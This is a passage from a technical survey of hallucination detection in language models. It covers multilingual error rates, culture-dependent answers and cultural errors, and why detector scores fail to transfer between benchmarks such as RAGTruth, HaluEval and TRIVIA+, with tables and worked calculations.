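Comparisons between languages also depend on how the rate of flagged errors is normalized. Thoresen and Smart point out that models split low-resource languages into more tokens, which gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. This affects the share of flagged answers most. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of tokens, independently of each other, it will flag about 10% of sound ten-token answers but 18% of sound twenty-token ones. Vague filler, however, lowers a rate per token, so a model that wrote general remarks in Sindhi and specific dates in Hebrew could have a lower rate in Sindhi without being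 more reliable.

On balance, the evidence favours a real disadvantage for low-resource languages, at least when people ask the same questions in each language. Datta and colleagues' multiple-choice results support this, since accuracy fell sharply in Bengali even though there were no names to match. The mFAVA result challenges this less than it first appears to, because of its formula and because its questions differed between languages. But it shows that a long answer in a low-resource language need not have a higher density of errors. The size of the Icelandic gap is still uncertain.

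To settle the dispute, researchers would need to ask the same models the same questions in many languages, on subjects from many regions so that English has no built-in advantage. They would also need a reference with equal coverage in every language, and native speakers to label a sample of the models' own answers, with no errors inserted. Those labels would show each detector's recall and false-alarm rate in every language. If the gap between languages remained after correcting for these rates, whether errors were counted per claim, per token or per answer, it would have to come from the models. A gap that appeared only per answer would probably come from differences in answer length.

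## Cultural errors that fact-checking misses

Asking the same question in every language is a fair comparison only if the right answer doesn't depend on where the user lives. Emergency numbers depend on location, as do the rules on prescription charges in the UK. People in Spain and Mexico would ask for the emergency number in the same words, but the right answer is 112 in Spain and 911 in Mexico.

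An unstated place can confuse a fact-checker, and so can disagreement among authorities, as with a disputed border. A passage may also seem wrong to people who live in the culture it describes, even though it contains no error that anyone could look up.

### Questions with an unstated place

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions that named no country, in 12 languages. In languages other than English, the replies included the US answer 50% of the time. Coincidence would explain only 26%, since some local answers match the US one. For example, Indonesia's legal drinking age is also 21.

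Many of these replies contained nothing false. In 17.5% of replies, the model gave a correct local answer and added the US one. For example, it answered a question in Korean by listing the phone codes of Korea, the US and Japan. In 6.5%, the US answer replaced the local one. One model, asked in French when the constitution was signed, gave the date of the US Constitution. A claim-by-claim checker would pass this reply because it names the document and gives the correct date, even though it probably answers the wrong question.

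The language of a question gives a model some indication of which country the user means. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) tested seven models on 60 questions about public rules and services, asked in English and Chinese, and found that the models tended to assume a country that matched the language. That guess is often sensible, but it is wrong for a Chinese speaker asking about the rules in Canada, where they live. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that, among countries that share a language, models favoured the populous ones, so a Spanish speaker in Bolivia is more likely than one in Mexico to get another country's answer.

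Translating a question can remove a clue about which country it concerns. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collected exam questions in 91 languages and translated them into English. On questions whose answers depend on the country, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 75.9% in the original language to 67.7% in English. On questions in subjects such as mathematics, it fell only from 77.0% to 76.0%. The original language probably helped the model guess the country, though poor translations of local terms may also have contributed to the larger drop.

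A grader can penalize a reply for guessing the user's country without evidence. When the user gives no sign of a country, *WildSEEK* (2026) fails a reply that presents US agencies, laws or dollar amounts as the norm. The reply passes if it prominently says the information is specific to the US or tells the user to check local rules. The rule covers only US defaults, so it would not catch a reply that assumed Indian law.

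The original question didn't name a country, so users in different countries interpret it differently. Once the country is named, whether the answer is true doesn't depend on where the user is. "The emergency number in Spain is 112" is just as true in Mexico.

### Disputed facts

Romanou and colleagues put voting ages and disputed events in the same category because exams in different countries accept different answers to both. That works for scoring exams, but a hallucination detector has to treat them differently. Naming a country determines the correct voting age but doesn't resolve a dispute over an event, because the two sides make incompatible claims about the same event.

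Egypt and Sudan both claim the Halaib Triangle, which Egypt controls. A map made in Cairo may put the area in Egypt, while one made in Khartoum may put it in Sudan. Either at least one map is wrong about who owns it, or the ownership is unsettled. A detector can check that Egypt controls the area and that Sudan claims it, since both statements are true for readers in either country. It would do better to label a flat statement of ownership "unknown" than to choose the answer by the user's location. If the user asks for the Sudanese government's position, the question has a definite answer.

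In some disputes, the evidence is much more one-sided. If a national curriculum denied a well-documented massacre, the denial would be false in that country too. An exam that marked the denial as correct would test knowledge of the curriculum rather than history. The scores in INCLUDE-2.0 combine results on disputed events with results on laws and regulations, so they don't measure how well models handle the disputes themselves.

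### Thin and thick errors

*JuICE* (2026) tests whether LLM judges can find cultural and linguistic errors in longer texts. Three models wrote stories, creative ideas and practical advice for the US, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. They wrote in English for all four countries, and also in Korean for South Korea, Indonesian for Indonesia and Bengali for Bangladesh. They produced 150 responses for each combination of country and language, or 1,050 in total.

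The researchers divide errors into thin ones, which someone can look up, and thick ones, which depend more on a local reader's judgment.

| Type | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Thin | Explicit language error | The Indonesian term given for soy milk means "soybean" |
| Thin | Cultural inaccuracy | A university appears to offer a degree that it doesn't have |
| Thick | Implicit language error | A product for Korean exam students says "Nailed It!" |
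| Thick | Incoherence | A pizza cone has capcay, a wet vegetable stir-fry, as its filling |
| Thick | Wrong specificity | Visitors to Indonesia need modest dress only at religious sites |
| Thick | Wrong connotation | The scent of jasmine suggests peace, though many Indonesians link it with spirits and death |
| Thick | Missing context | A list of Indonesia's minority religions omits Catholicism and Confucianism |

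Some of these examples could fit more than one type. Anyone can look up Indonesia's official religions, for instance. When the researchers tested the categories on 191 errors, agreement was only moderate, both between two people (kappa 0.59) and between a person and the model that assigned most of the labels (0.56).

The annotators were 44 native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the country concerned. Two of them marked errors in each response, and so did Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Human annotators then reviewed the marked spans and kept only those that every reviewer agreed were errors. The final set contains 7,470 error spans, of which 40.5% are thick. The share was higher among errors that people found (46.5%) than among those found by Gemini (39.1%) or GPT-5.1 (24.0%).

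### What claim verification misses

The researchers also tried a claim-by-claim checker on the same responses. A model extracted the claims each sentence implied about the country. For example, a sentence saying that a character's mother had made paratha implied that paratha is a common breakfast in Bangladesh. The checker then looked for evidence and counted a sentence as an error if at least one of its claims turned up none.

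| Evidence | Unsupported claims, out of 15,134 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 11,052 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Google Search | 2,958 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Wikipedia covers few everyday details, so the checker flagged many harmless ones. Google Search supported far more of the claims, but a true claim can still be used in the wrong context. One response correctly described *han* as a Korean concept of collective grief, but presented it as mourning for the dead at funerals. Annotators objected because *han* is a much broader historical feeling. In all, 2,122 sentences contained both a claim that the search supported and an error that annotators had confirmed. The scores make claim verification look somewhat worse than it is, because the data also include grammar and vocabulary errors that it isn't designed to find.

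Another test checked whether responses agreed with documented cultural norms. One response said that modern Korean bakeries sometimes use black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. The judge accepted this because it seemed to fit a documented norm that garlic bread in Korea is often sweet. Korean annotators rejected it because black garlic isn't used in those desserts. *JuICE* classifies the error as incoherence.

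But the black garlic sentence is also a factual claim. Because it includes the word "sometimes", it could be true even if only a few bakeries sold black garlic ice cream. Searching Korean menus would be a better test than a reader's sense of what is normal. The jasmine example is a clearer case of a thick error, because nobody can look up what the smell suggests in a particular story.

### How well LLM judges find the errors

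In the main test, a judge saw the request and the response and marked the errors. A mark counted as correct if its overlap (IoU) with a confirmed error was above 0.2.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

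Newer models may do better. The six best judges each found 38% to 69% of the cultural inaccuracies, but only 19% to 31% of the cases of missing context. This gap is unsurprising because detecting missing context requires knowledge of what a local reader would expect.

The scores probably favour the Gemini judges, because an earlier Gemini model helped find the errors. People found an average of 2.26 errors per response, compared with about seven in the final data, so most of the labels seem to have started as model suggestions. On the errors that people found themselves, the best recall was 0.48 and the best F1 was 0.26. The F1 is hard to interpret, because a judge presumably lost precision whenever it marked a real error that only the models had found.

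The main results may also understate precision. Reviewers accepted 84% to 93% of the errors that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had suggested, depending on country and language, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's precision was only 46%. Some of its apparent false alarms were probably real errors that no reviewer had seen.

The consensus rule makes the labels more reliable, but it removes errors that only some local readers notice. The second annotator accepted 64% of the errors the first had found in the US responses, compared with 87% in the Bengali responses. Most of the errors found in the US responses were thick, while most in the Bengali responses were thin, so the rule may have removed a larger share of the thick errors, which the benchmark was meant to capture, than of the thin ones.

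The researchers recruited annotators mainly through universities and Prolific, an online platform for study participants. Of the Korean annotators, 80% were under 25 and 90% were women. Of the Bangladeshi annotators, 71% were under 25 and 93% were men. Nobody outside the US group was over 44. Older people might object to different things, especially in stories about family life or religious customs.

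### Adding the categories to the prompt

The researchers then gave Gemma 4 31B definitions of the error categories and examples of each. Recall rose by 6.8 percentage points for thick errors and 4.5 for thin ones. Overall precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52, and F1 barely changed, from 0.43 to 0.44.

These figures imply that, for every 100 confirmed errors, the original prompt found about 34 and raised 23 false alarms, while the longer prompt found about 39 and raised 35. The longer prompt may be worthwhile if a local editor reviews every flag, but not if the system blocks flagged text automatically.

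When the prompt gave examples of only thin errors, recall fell in four of the five thick categories. Two Gemini judges showed a similar trade-off, with higher recall, lower precision and a slightly lower F1. Telling a judge what to look for can help it use what it knows, but it can't supply knowledge the model never acquired, for example about Indonesian funerals.

### Stereotypes and excuses for falsehood

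A detector that relies on local readers could end up enforcing stereotypes. In one example from *JuICE*, an annotator objects to a character holding a soda in a Seoul sports bar because beer is the norm during big football matches. But some Koreans don't drink, and a story may well be about one of them, so a single soda is weak evidence of an error. A model that gave every Korean character a soda would misrepresent the country, even if each story was plausible, and a detector that judges one story at a time would miss that pattern.

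Thick categories can also catch stereotypes. Annotators objected to a story that seemed to treat a Black man with a background in factory work as an unlikely tutor, and to an Indonesian text that equated religious activities with Islamic study, although the country recognizes six religions. The main danger is treating one group's expectations as a rule for everyone in the country. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha et al., 2025) warns against treating culture as a set of fixed facts. It notes that an emphasis on individual liberty in discussions of gun control may seem typically American, but many Americans put public safety first.

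Oh and colleagues argue that recognizing cultural differences does not mean accepting every norm. They are responding to the worry that cultural criteria would let any error be defended as a local point of view. It helps to distinguish describing a belief from endorsing it. The statement "Many people in this town believe that the herb cures malaria" may be true even if the herb does not cure malaria there or anywhere else. Local readers are good judges of whether the belief is common, but they have no special authority on whether the herb works.

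### Norms applied to the wrong people

Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPEBENCH*, tested whether models know whom a norm applies to. They collected 2,348 norms that are each specific to one of 49 countries, such as the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice, and 975 that they consider universal, such as the ban on torture. They ran several tests in English on 21 models. The table shows the range of error rates in three of these tests.

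| Test | Local norm treated as universal | Universal norm treated as local |
|---|---|---|
| Label the norm "universal" or "specific" | At most 7.6% | 0.2% to 70.0% |
| Judge separately whether the norm is tied to each of four countries | Up to 33.0% | At most 1.9% |
| Respond to a user who has made the mistake | 1.8% to 17.1% | 44.3% to 86.5% |

The question format changed which error was more common, so one test can't show whether a model generally applies norms too widely or too narrowly. Six models labelled at least 97% of the norms correctly, but when a user made a mistaken statement, the models still accepted it or gave further wrong guidance in 40% to 42% of cases.

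The 33% figure probably counts some correct answers as errors. In that test, linking a local norm to any country other than the listed source is an error. But the chopstick taboo also exists in Japan, so a model that links it to both China and Japan is right. Models confused neighbouring countries more often than distant ones, as we would expect if neighbours share some norms. The same problem may affect a test of norms assigned to the wrong country, where models gave harmful responses to 41% to 71% of the statements.

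A graded measure would handle shared norms better. Ohashi and Iyatomi (2026), in *Conceptual Cultural Index*, ask a language model how common a practice is in each country, on a scale from 0 to 1:

> index = score in the target country − average score in the comparison countries

If a practice scores 0.9 in Japan, 0.8 in Korea and 0.1 in France, its index for Japan is 0.1 when compared with Korea alone and 0.8 when compared with France alone. The index makes the choice of comparison countries explicit. The researchers tested it only for Japan, and its scores depend on what the model knows about each country.

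Error rates for norms labelled "universal" measure agreement with Liang and colleagues' moral standard as well as knowledge of the world. A detector can check whether the Universal Declaration of Human Rights prohibits torture for everyone, but whether a moral rule binds people who reject it is a philosophical question that cannot be settled by looking it up. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that people reasonably disagree about which norms are universal.

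### Local facts and ordinary benchmarks

Many cultural errors are factual errors, but the evidence needed to check them may be hard to find in English. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,064 questions in 11 languages, which native speakers wrote from local sources. Each question has one short, verifiable answer. The table shows results for four of the 21 models tested.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not answered |
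|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 29.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 43.2% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 34.1% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 21.7% | 38.8% |

Claude Opus 4.7 gave the fewest wrong answers of all 21 models. Its combined score, which also penalizes abstention, was 11.3 in Chinese, compared with 43.9 for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers call this a collapse, but the newer model may just have declined to answer more of the Chinese questions.

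A model's stated confidence was little help in spotting errors. When models reported more than 90% confidence, most of them were right only 20% to 50% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 34 points for GPT-5.2, which the researchers describe as reasonably calibrated, and 68 for Qwen3-Next.

Among up to 32 sampled answers per question, the best was often much better than the worst, but someone has to know the right answer to pick it. Chen and colleagues see this variation as a sign of unstable knowledge, though a detector that compares samples can use it.

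With web search, GPT-5.2 gained 4 to 5 percentage points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly improved. An audit found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 questions in other languages, so a checker limited to English sources could rarely confirm a correct answer. Similarly, in a study by Romanou and colleagues, the four leading models scored an average of 14.5 points lower on facts found mainly in local sources than on widely documented facts about a region.

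Cultural knowledge also matters in benchmarks that few people would call cultural. MMLU is a widely used English exam covering 57 subjects, and developers often translate it to test other languages. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had annotators review 50 questions from each subject and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. The share was 68% in the humanities but about 3% in science and mathematics. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture labels.

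The choice of questions affected the ranking of the 14 models tested. Compared with the ranking on the whole sample, the order changed an average of 5.7 times per language on the culturally sensitive questions and 3.4 times on the rest. A model can therefore look better in Hindi partly because it knows more about the US.

Most of these questions still have one correct answer. The date of an American Civil War battle, for example, is the same in Delhi as in Washington. Questions about law are more likely to have answers that depend on the country. If an American exam question doesn't mention the US, its Hindi translation may have a different correct answer for a reader in India, and that answer would be wrong according to the original answer key. Adding "under US law" would fix the question, though it would still test knowledge that few Hindi speakers need.

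## Why a detector's score does not carry over to another benchmark

A detector's score can change greatly with the benchmark. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to detect hallucinations in answers based on documents. Its F1 was 0.996 when they trained and tested it on HaluEval, but 0.67 when they trained and tested it on RAGTruth's questions.

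Belikova and Rykov argue that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together. In slightly simplified form, their definition is:

> S(d; B) = average over the examples in B of μ(Π(d(x, y, E)), ℓ)

The detector d takes the input x, the output y and any evidence E. Π converts its verdict into the form that the benchmark B uses, and μ scores the result against the benchmark's label ℓ. The score therefore depends on the inputs, the conversion, the scoring rule and the labels as well as on the detector itself.

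When a detector scores each word but a benchmark has one label per answer, the method of combining the scores can determine whether an answer is flagged. Suppose a detector gives one wrong date in a 100-word answer a score of 0.95 and every other word 0.05. The highest score, 0.95, would flag the answer, but the average, about 0.06, would not.

### Unit, origin and labels

Belikova and Rykov compare benchmarks by the unit they judge (a response, a span or a claim), the origin of their errors and their label scheme. To illustrate the effect of the unit, they give an example in which the same set of marks from a detector scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotations cover characters, words, entities or sentences, each with its usual metric. Even a claim checker that verifies every claim correctly can lose points if the program that splits the response into claims leaves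 out a name.

The errors in a benchmark may be natural, provoked or synthetic. RAGTruth's are natural, since models made them while trying to do the task. PsiloQA provoked errors by withholding the text that a model needed to answer, and HaluEval-Wild picked real user requests that were likely to cause errors. HaluEval told a model to write false answers, so its errors are synthetic.

Synthetic errors are easy to produce and come with labels, but a detector may learn patterns specific to whatever produced them, as the mFAVA detector seems to have done with GPT-4. Natural errors can also be unrepresentative if someone selects them, as with the hard cases in FaithBench.

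A detector's score also depends on what causes the errors in the benchmark. A model may have seen Haruki Murakami's name next to the Nobel Prize so often that it confidently names him as a winner every time. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) grouped questions by how often the names in the question and the answer occur together. Every detector it tested got worse as that association grew stronger, and most were barely better than chance in the strongest group. The same detector will therefore score lower on a benchmark with many such errors than on one where most errors are random.

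A benchmark's label scheme determines which failures readers can identify from a detector's score. Suppose a detector finds every contradiction but no unsupported additions, and two benchmarks contain only these two kinds of hallucination. Its recall is 80% on the benchmark where 80% of the hallucinations are contradictions, and 20% on the one where 20% are contradictions. If both benchmarks label answers only as hallucinated or not, readers can't tell from the scores why recall differs.

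Benchmarks can use similar labels for different things, so a detector's score on one may not carry over to another. DiaHalu, a benchmark of conversations, has a category for irrelevant replies. A claim checker such as FActScore would pass an irrelevant reply if everything in it was true.

### Spans with more than one reasonable boundary

The Mu-SHROOM competition released each annotator's marks separately, so Belikova and Rykov could test how much a span score depends on whose marks count as correct. They used 154 English examples with 1,665 sets of marks. Of the pairs that differed, 22.3% were nested, as when one person marks "Murakami" and another marks "Haruki Murakami".

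Both choices seem reasonable, but exact span F1 gives credit only for identical boundaries. Belikova and Rykov therefore propose Span Coverage F1:

> P = predicted spans that lie inside a reference span ÷ all predicted spans
>
> R = reference spans that contain a predicted span ÷ all reference spans
>
> Span Coverage F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

If the reference span is "Haruki Murakami", a detector scores 1 for marking "Murakami" but 0 for marking "Haruki Murakami won", because the second span extends beyond the reference.

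To compare the metrics, they treated each annotator in turn as the detector and the others as the reference. The reference was either the characters that a majority of the others had marked or those that at least one of them had marked (the union). The last column of the table shows a separate test, in which the "detector" marks a single character inside each reference span.

| Metric | Majority | Union | One character per span |
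|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.057 |
| IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.031 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

The same human marks score much worse on one metric and much better on another when the reference is the union rather than the majority's marks. Span Coverage F1 rises partly because any span that fits inside the majority's marks also fits inside the wider union. That part of the rise is not evidence that the union is the better reference.

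The new metric's main weakness is that it doesn't penalize a detector for marking only a small part of each error. In the one-character test, marks covering only 3.1% of the reference text get a perfect score. Tuning a detector to this metric would therefore favor marking as little as possible. Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting it alongside IoU or character F1, which measure how much of each error the detector found.

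### Precision at different base rates

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on 600 answers. Four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters each answered 50 questions from each of three sets. They hallucinated in 2.5% of their answers on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions), 74% on Natural Questions (real Google searches) and 93% on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). These rates reflect the small models and the choice of questions as much as the subjects. Larger models would presumably do much better on the last two sets.

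Suppose again that a detector catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of sound answers. If r is its recall, f its false-alarm rate and b the base rate, then:

> precision = r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The table applies this to 2,000 answers at each of the three base rates.

| Base rate | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Precision | Hallucinated share of passed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
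| 2.5% | 40 of 50 | 195 of 1,950 | 17% | 0.6% |
| 74% | 1,184 of 1,480 | 52 of 520 | 96% | 39% |
| 93% | 1,488 of 1,860 | 14 of 140 | 99% | 75% |

At the lowest hallucination rate, a reviewer has to read about six flagged answers to find one hallucination, but an answer that the detector passes is almost certainly free of hallucinations. At the highest rate, nearly every flagged answer is hallucinated, but so are three quarters of the answers the detector passes.

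Cherif also tested whether a threshold chosen on one set of questions worked on another. Averaged over the six methods, thresholds tuned on TruthfulQA had an F1 of 0.85 on TruthfulQA, 0.82 on Natural Questions and 0.06 on ARC-Challenge. The first two scores are high mostly because most answers in those sets were hallucinated, so they are weak evidence that the thresholds transfer. A program that flagged every answer would score higher, with 0.96 on TruthfulQA and 0.85 on Natural Questions. The ARC-Challenge results are also unreliable because they depend on only five hallucinated answers.

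Three of the methods, including semantic entropy, tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than false ones. Cherif suggests that small models repeat a misconception when they are wrong but vary their answers more when they are right. A method that assumes that wrong answers vary more would then rank the answers backwards. Cherif reversed these three methods' scores before comparing them with the others, but a developer would need labelled answers to know that the scores needed reversing.

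The base rate can also change within one set of answers if the unit being judged changes. *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) turned 1,350 RAGTruth answers into networks of linked words. About 51% of the answers contained a hallucination, but only 7.4% of the links did. A detector with the recall and false-alarm rate in the table would have a precision of 89% for answers and 39% for links.

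### What detectors learned from RAGTruth

AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate when all the answers come from one setting. It can be misleading when a benchmark pools tasks with different base rates, because a detector can score well just by recognizing the task. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in published results on RAGTruth.

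They focused on ReDeEP, a leading detector at the time, which uses a model's internals to estimate how much the model relied on the supplied text and how much on its own memory. They compared it with a simple linear probe and with a rule that flags every business description and passes everything else. The table shows AUROC on responses from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters.

| Detector | Business descriptions | Questions | Summaries | All three together |
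|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Linear probe | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Flag business descriptions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The rule can't distinguish between good and bad responses within a task, so its AUROC there is 0.50 by definition, but it still comes close to ReDeEP on the pooled data. The published figures imply that 123 of the 150 business descriptions in the test set were hallucinated, compared with 52 of the 150 answers and 51 of the 150 summaries. Because the rule flags every business description and nothing else, it catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses (54%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 sound ones (12%). For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is the average of the share of hallucinated responses caught and the share of sound responses passed, here (0.54 + 0.88) ÷ 2 = 0.71.

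A detector could easily learn to use the type of task as a shortcut for predicting hallucinations. RAGTruth supplies the facts about each business in JSON, a format full of brackets and field names, and a linear probe could tell without error from the model's activations whether the prompt contained JSON. That doesn't prove that ReDeEP used this cue, but its pooled score is well above its score on any single task, so much of its apparent success must come from differences between the tasks.

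Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on one RAGTruth task and tested them on the others. These are the AUROCs for a linear probe:

| Trained on | Tested on business descriptions | Tested on questions | Tested on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Questions | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Summaries | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Most of the transfer scores are close to chance, but the probe was also weak on the tasks it was trained on. It used the layer of the model that had worked best on the pooled data, which may have been a poor choice for single tasks. The near-chance scores are therefore weaker evidence about transfer than they might seem.

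The detectors did no better on a different dataset. After training or tuning on RAGTruth, the linear probe scored 0.51 and ReDeEP 0.52 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. But the criterion also changed. RAGTruth's annotators looked for unsupported text, while a Llama judge labelled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers. A detector could be good at finding unsupported text and still score lower under the second criterion.

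Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing any new detector with naive rules and linear probes, and tuning it on one dataset before testing it on another. They accept that later methods might transfer better.

### Later evidence on transfer

Some later methods transfer better, at least between similar tasks. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had a separate "observer" model read the source, the question and the finished response, and trained a linear probe on the observer's activations. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.894 on the pooled RAGTruth data and averaged 0.859 when the three tasks were scored separately. The probe therefore did more than recognize the task, although pooling raised its score somewhat. One likely reason for the better transfer is that the probe averaged the activations over the whole response. Dubanowska and colleagues' linear probe used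 only the last token, and Rathmayr and colleagues found that, in every comparison, averaging beat the single token positions they tried.

Probes trained only on RAGTruth had an AUROC on HaluEval of 0.84 to 0.94 for questions, 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries, across four different observers. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the lower scores for dialogue. But it does contain summaries, and the scores for those were also low. The same task can therefore differ too much between benchmarks for a detector to work equally well on both.

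Thresholds transferred less well than rankings. On responses by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which were hallucinated, the best probe still had an AUROC above 0.8. But its F1 at the default threshold was about 0.40, compared with 0.76 on the whole test set. A developer could probably keep the probe but would have to choose a new threshold.

Using an observer also helps a detector transfer between the models being checked. *CHORD* (2026) tested three established kinds of probe on three models of about 8 billion parameters. The probes worked well on the model that had supplied their training data but were almost random on the other two. An observer largely avoids this problem because it reads every model's text in the same way. When Rathmayr and colleagues left one of RAGTruth's six models out of the training data, AUROC fell by at most about 0.02. However, all six models date from 2023,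 and their responses share one set of annotation rules.

Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, found that their detector transferred well between four sets of English questions. It measures how uncertain a model's next-word prediction is at each layer. When they trained it on one set and tested it on another, AUROC averaged 0.848, compared with 0.738 and 0.678 for two older probes. Half the examples in every set were hallucinated, so the detector couldn't have gained anything by identifying which set an example came from. But the questions in all four sets have fairly short answers, and the researchers don't claim that the detector would transfer to everything else.

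Studies of individual "hallucination neurons", whose activity predicts errors, seem to disagree on whether a detector works in a new domain. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that a probe trained on general trivia questions had an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions, higher than its 0.811 on trivia. But *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) reports that average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 across domains.

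The difference probably comes from the range of tasks. The study with good transfer used three sets of factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi's six domains included moral judgments, the sentiment of financial news and security flaws in code. They counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, although failing to spot a flaw in a program is closer to an ordinary mistake. Transfer was better than average, at about 0.7, between law and science, which both involved choosing an answer by reasoning.

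Some of Vaddi and Vaddi's probes ranked answers backwards. One trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral questions, so it usually gave correct answers a higher hallucination score than wrong ones. They suggest that the same neurons can signal errors in one domain and correct answers in another. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned to recognize "yes" answers, which could be mostly wrong in one domain and mostly right in the other. Some test sets were also very small, with as few as 26 examples.

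### TRIVIA+ and a plain LLM judge

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues list seven properties that a benchmark for detectors should have:

- natural errors
- test labels checked by people
- long source texts
- training labels with realistic mistakes
- both contradictions and unsupported additions
- responses from several models
- several subject areas

Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+ to have all seven properties on their list, since none of the 23 earlier benchmarks they reviewed did. It contains 3,224 answers, 35% of them hallucinated, with sources of up to 94,000 characters. The list omits some properties that matter for transfer, such as covering several tasks, and TRIVIA+ contains only question answering. It also isn't a random sample of natural errors, because to find more hallucinations, Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which one model's answer shared very few words with the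 reference answer.

They tested detectors on TRIVIA+ and three other benchmarks. The table shows F1, with a calculated row for a program that flags everything.

| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth questions | Dolly | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 0.996 | 0.67 | not tested | 0.66 |
| Plain LLM judge | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
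| Flag everything | 0.67 | about 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

HaluEval is the only one of the four benchmarks with synthetic errors, and every detector did best on it. When Chen and colleagues plotted the answers by the similarity of their text, HaluEval's false answers were grouped separately from its true ones, while natural errors were mixed in with the correct answers. The trained detector probably learned what HaluEval's false answers look like.

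Part of the gap comes from the base rate of hallucinations, which is 50% in HaluEval but about 18% in the RAGTruth test questions. The published figures imply that the trained detector caught 70% of RAGTruth's hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 9% of its sound answers. With those rates and a base rate of 50%, its F1 would be about 0.78 instead of 0.67. The difference in base rate therefore accounts for roughly a third of the gap, and most of the rest presumably comes from differences in the hallucinations themselves.

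The plain judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a carefully written prompt and no examples. It did slightly better than the trained detector on TRIVIA+ and slightly worse on RAGTruth. Adding examples or using a tool to improve the prompt made little difference on TRIVIA+. In the original RAGTruth study, by contrast, prompted judges did worse than trained detectors. The plain judge also did better on sources of more than 5,000 characters, with an F1 of 0.62 compared with 0.50 for the trained detector, though the base rate of hallucinations may also vary with length.

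Good labels for such texts are hard to get. Even after training, TRIVIA+'s annotators were individually right only about 77% of the time, so each sentence needed up to six votes. Many developers use a model's labels instead. To find out what harm this does, Chen and colleagues made four imperfect sets of labels. One came from an LLM judge that was right about 75% of the time. Two contained labels from annotators who had disagreed with the final label, and the fourth had labels changed at random.

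Imperfect training labels lowered the trained detector's F1 only slightly, from 0.66 to between 0.63 and 0.64 with all four sets. In this experiment, random label mistakes lowered it as much as realistic ones, although the paper's introduction describes realistic mistakes as especially harmful.

Imperfect test labels were far more misleading. A version of the judge with three examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.93 against the judge's labels, but the same verdicts scored only 0.69 against the human labels. The two judges made many of the same mistakes, and these counted as correct answers. Random label changes instead lowered the score to 0.61, because they marked some of the detector's correct verdicts as wrong.

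## Making detectors adjust to their setting

A service that handles summaries, stories and code needs a detector whose criterion can change from one output to the next. The detector has to identify the kind of output and the reference to check it against, then give a judge both the reference and the rules for using it. It also has to deal with unclear cases and apply a suitable threshold. Most of the evidence concerns one of these steps at a time.

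### Identifying the output and its reference

*vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes software that directs requests to different language models. One part, HaluGate, uses a small classifier to decide whether a request calls for fact-checking. Between 40% and 60% of requests don't, and their responses go through unchecked. For the rest, a second model marks spans that the supplied context doesn't support, and a third separates those that contradict the context from those that are merely unsupported. The operator can then block the response, add a warning, pass the result to other software or just log it. Because the classifier uses little computation, skipping half of the requests cuts the computation needed for checking by about half.

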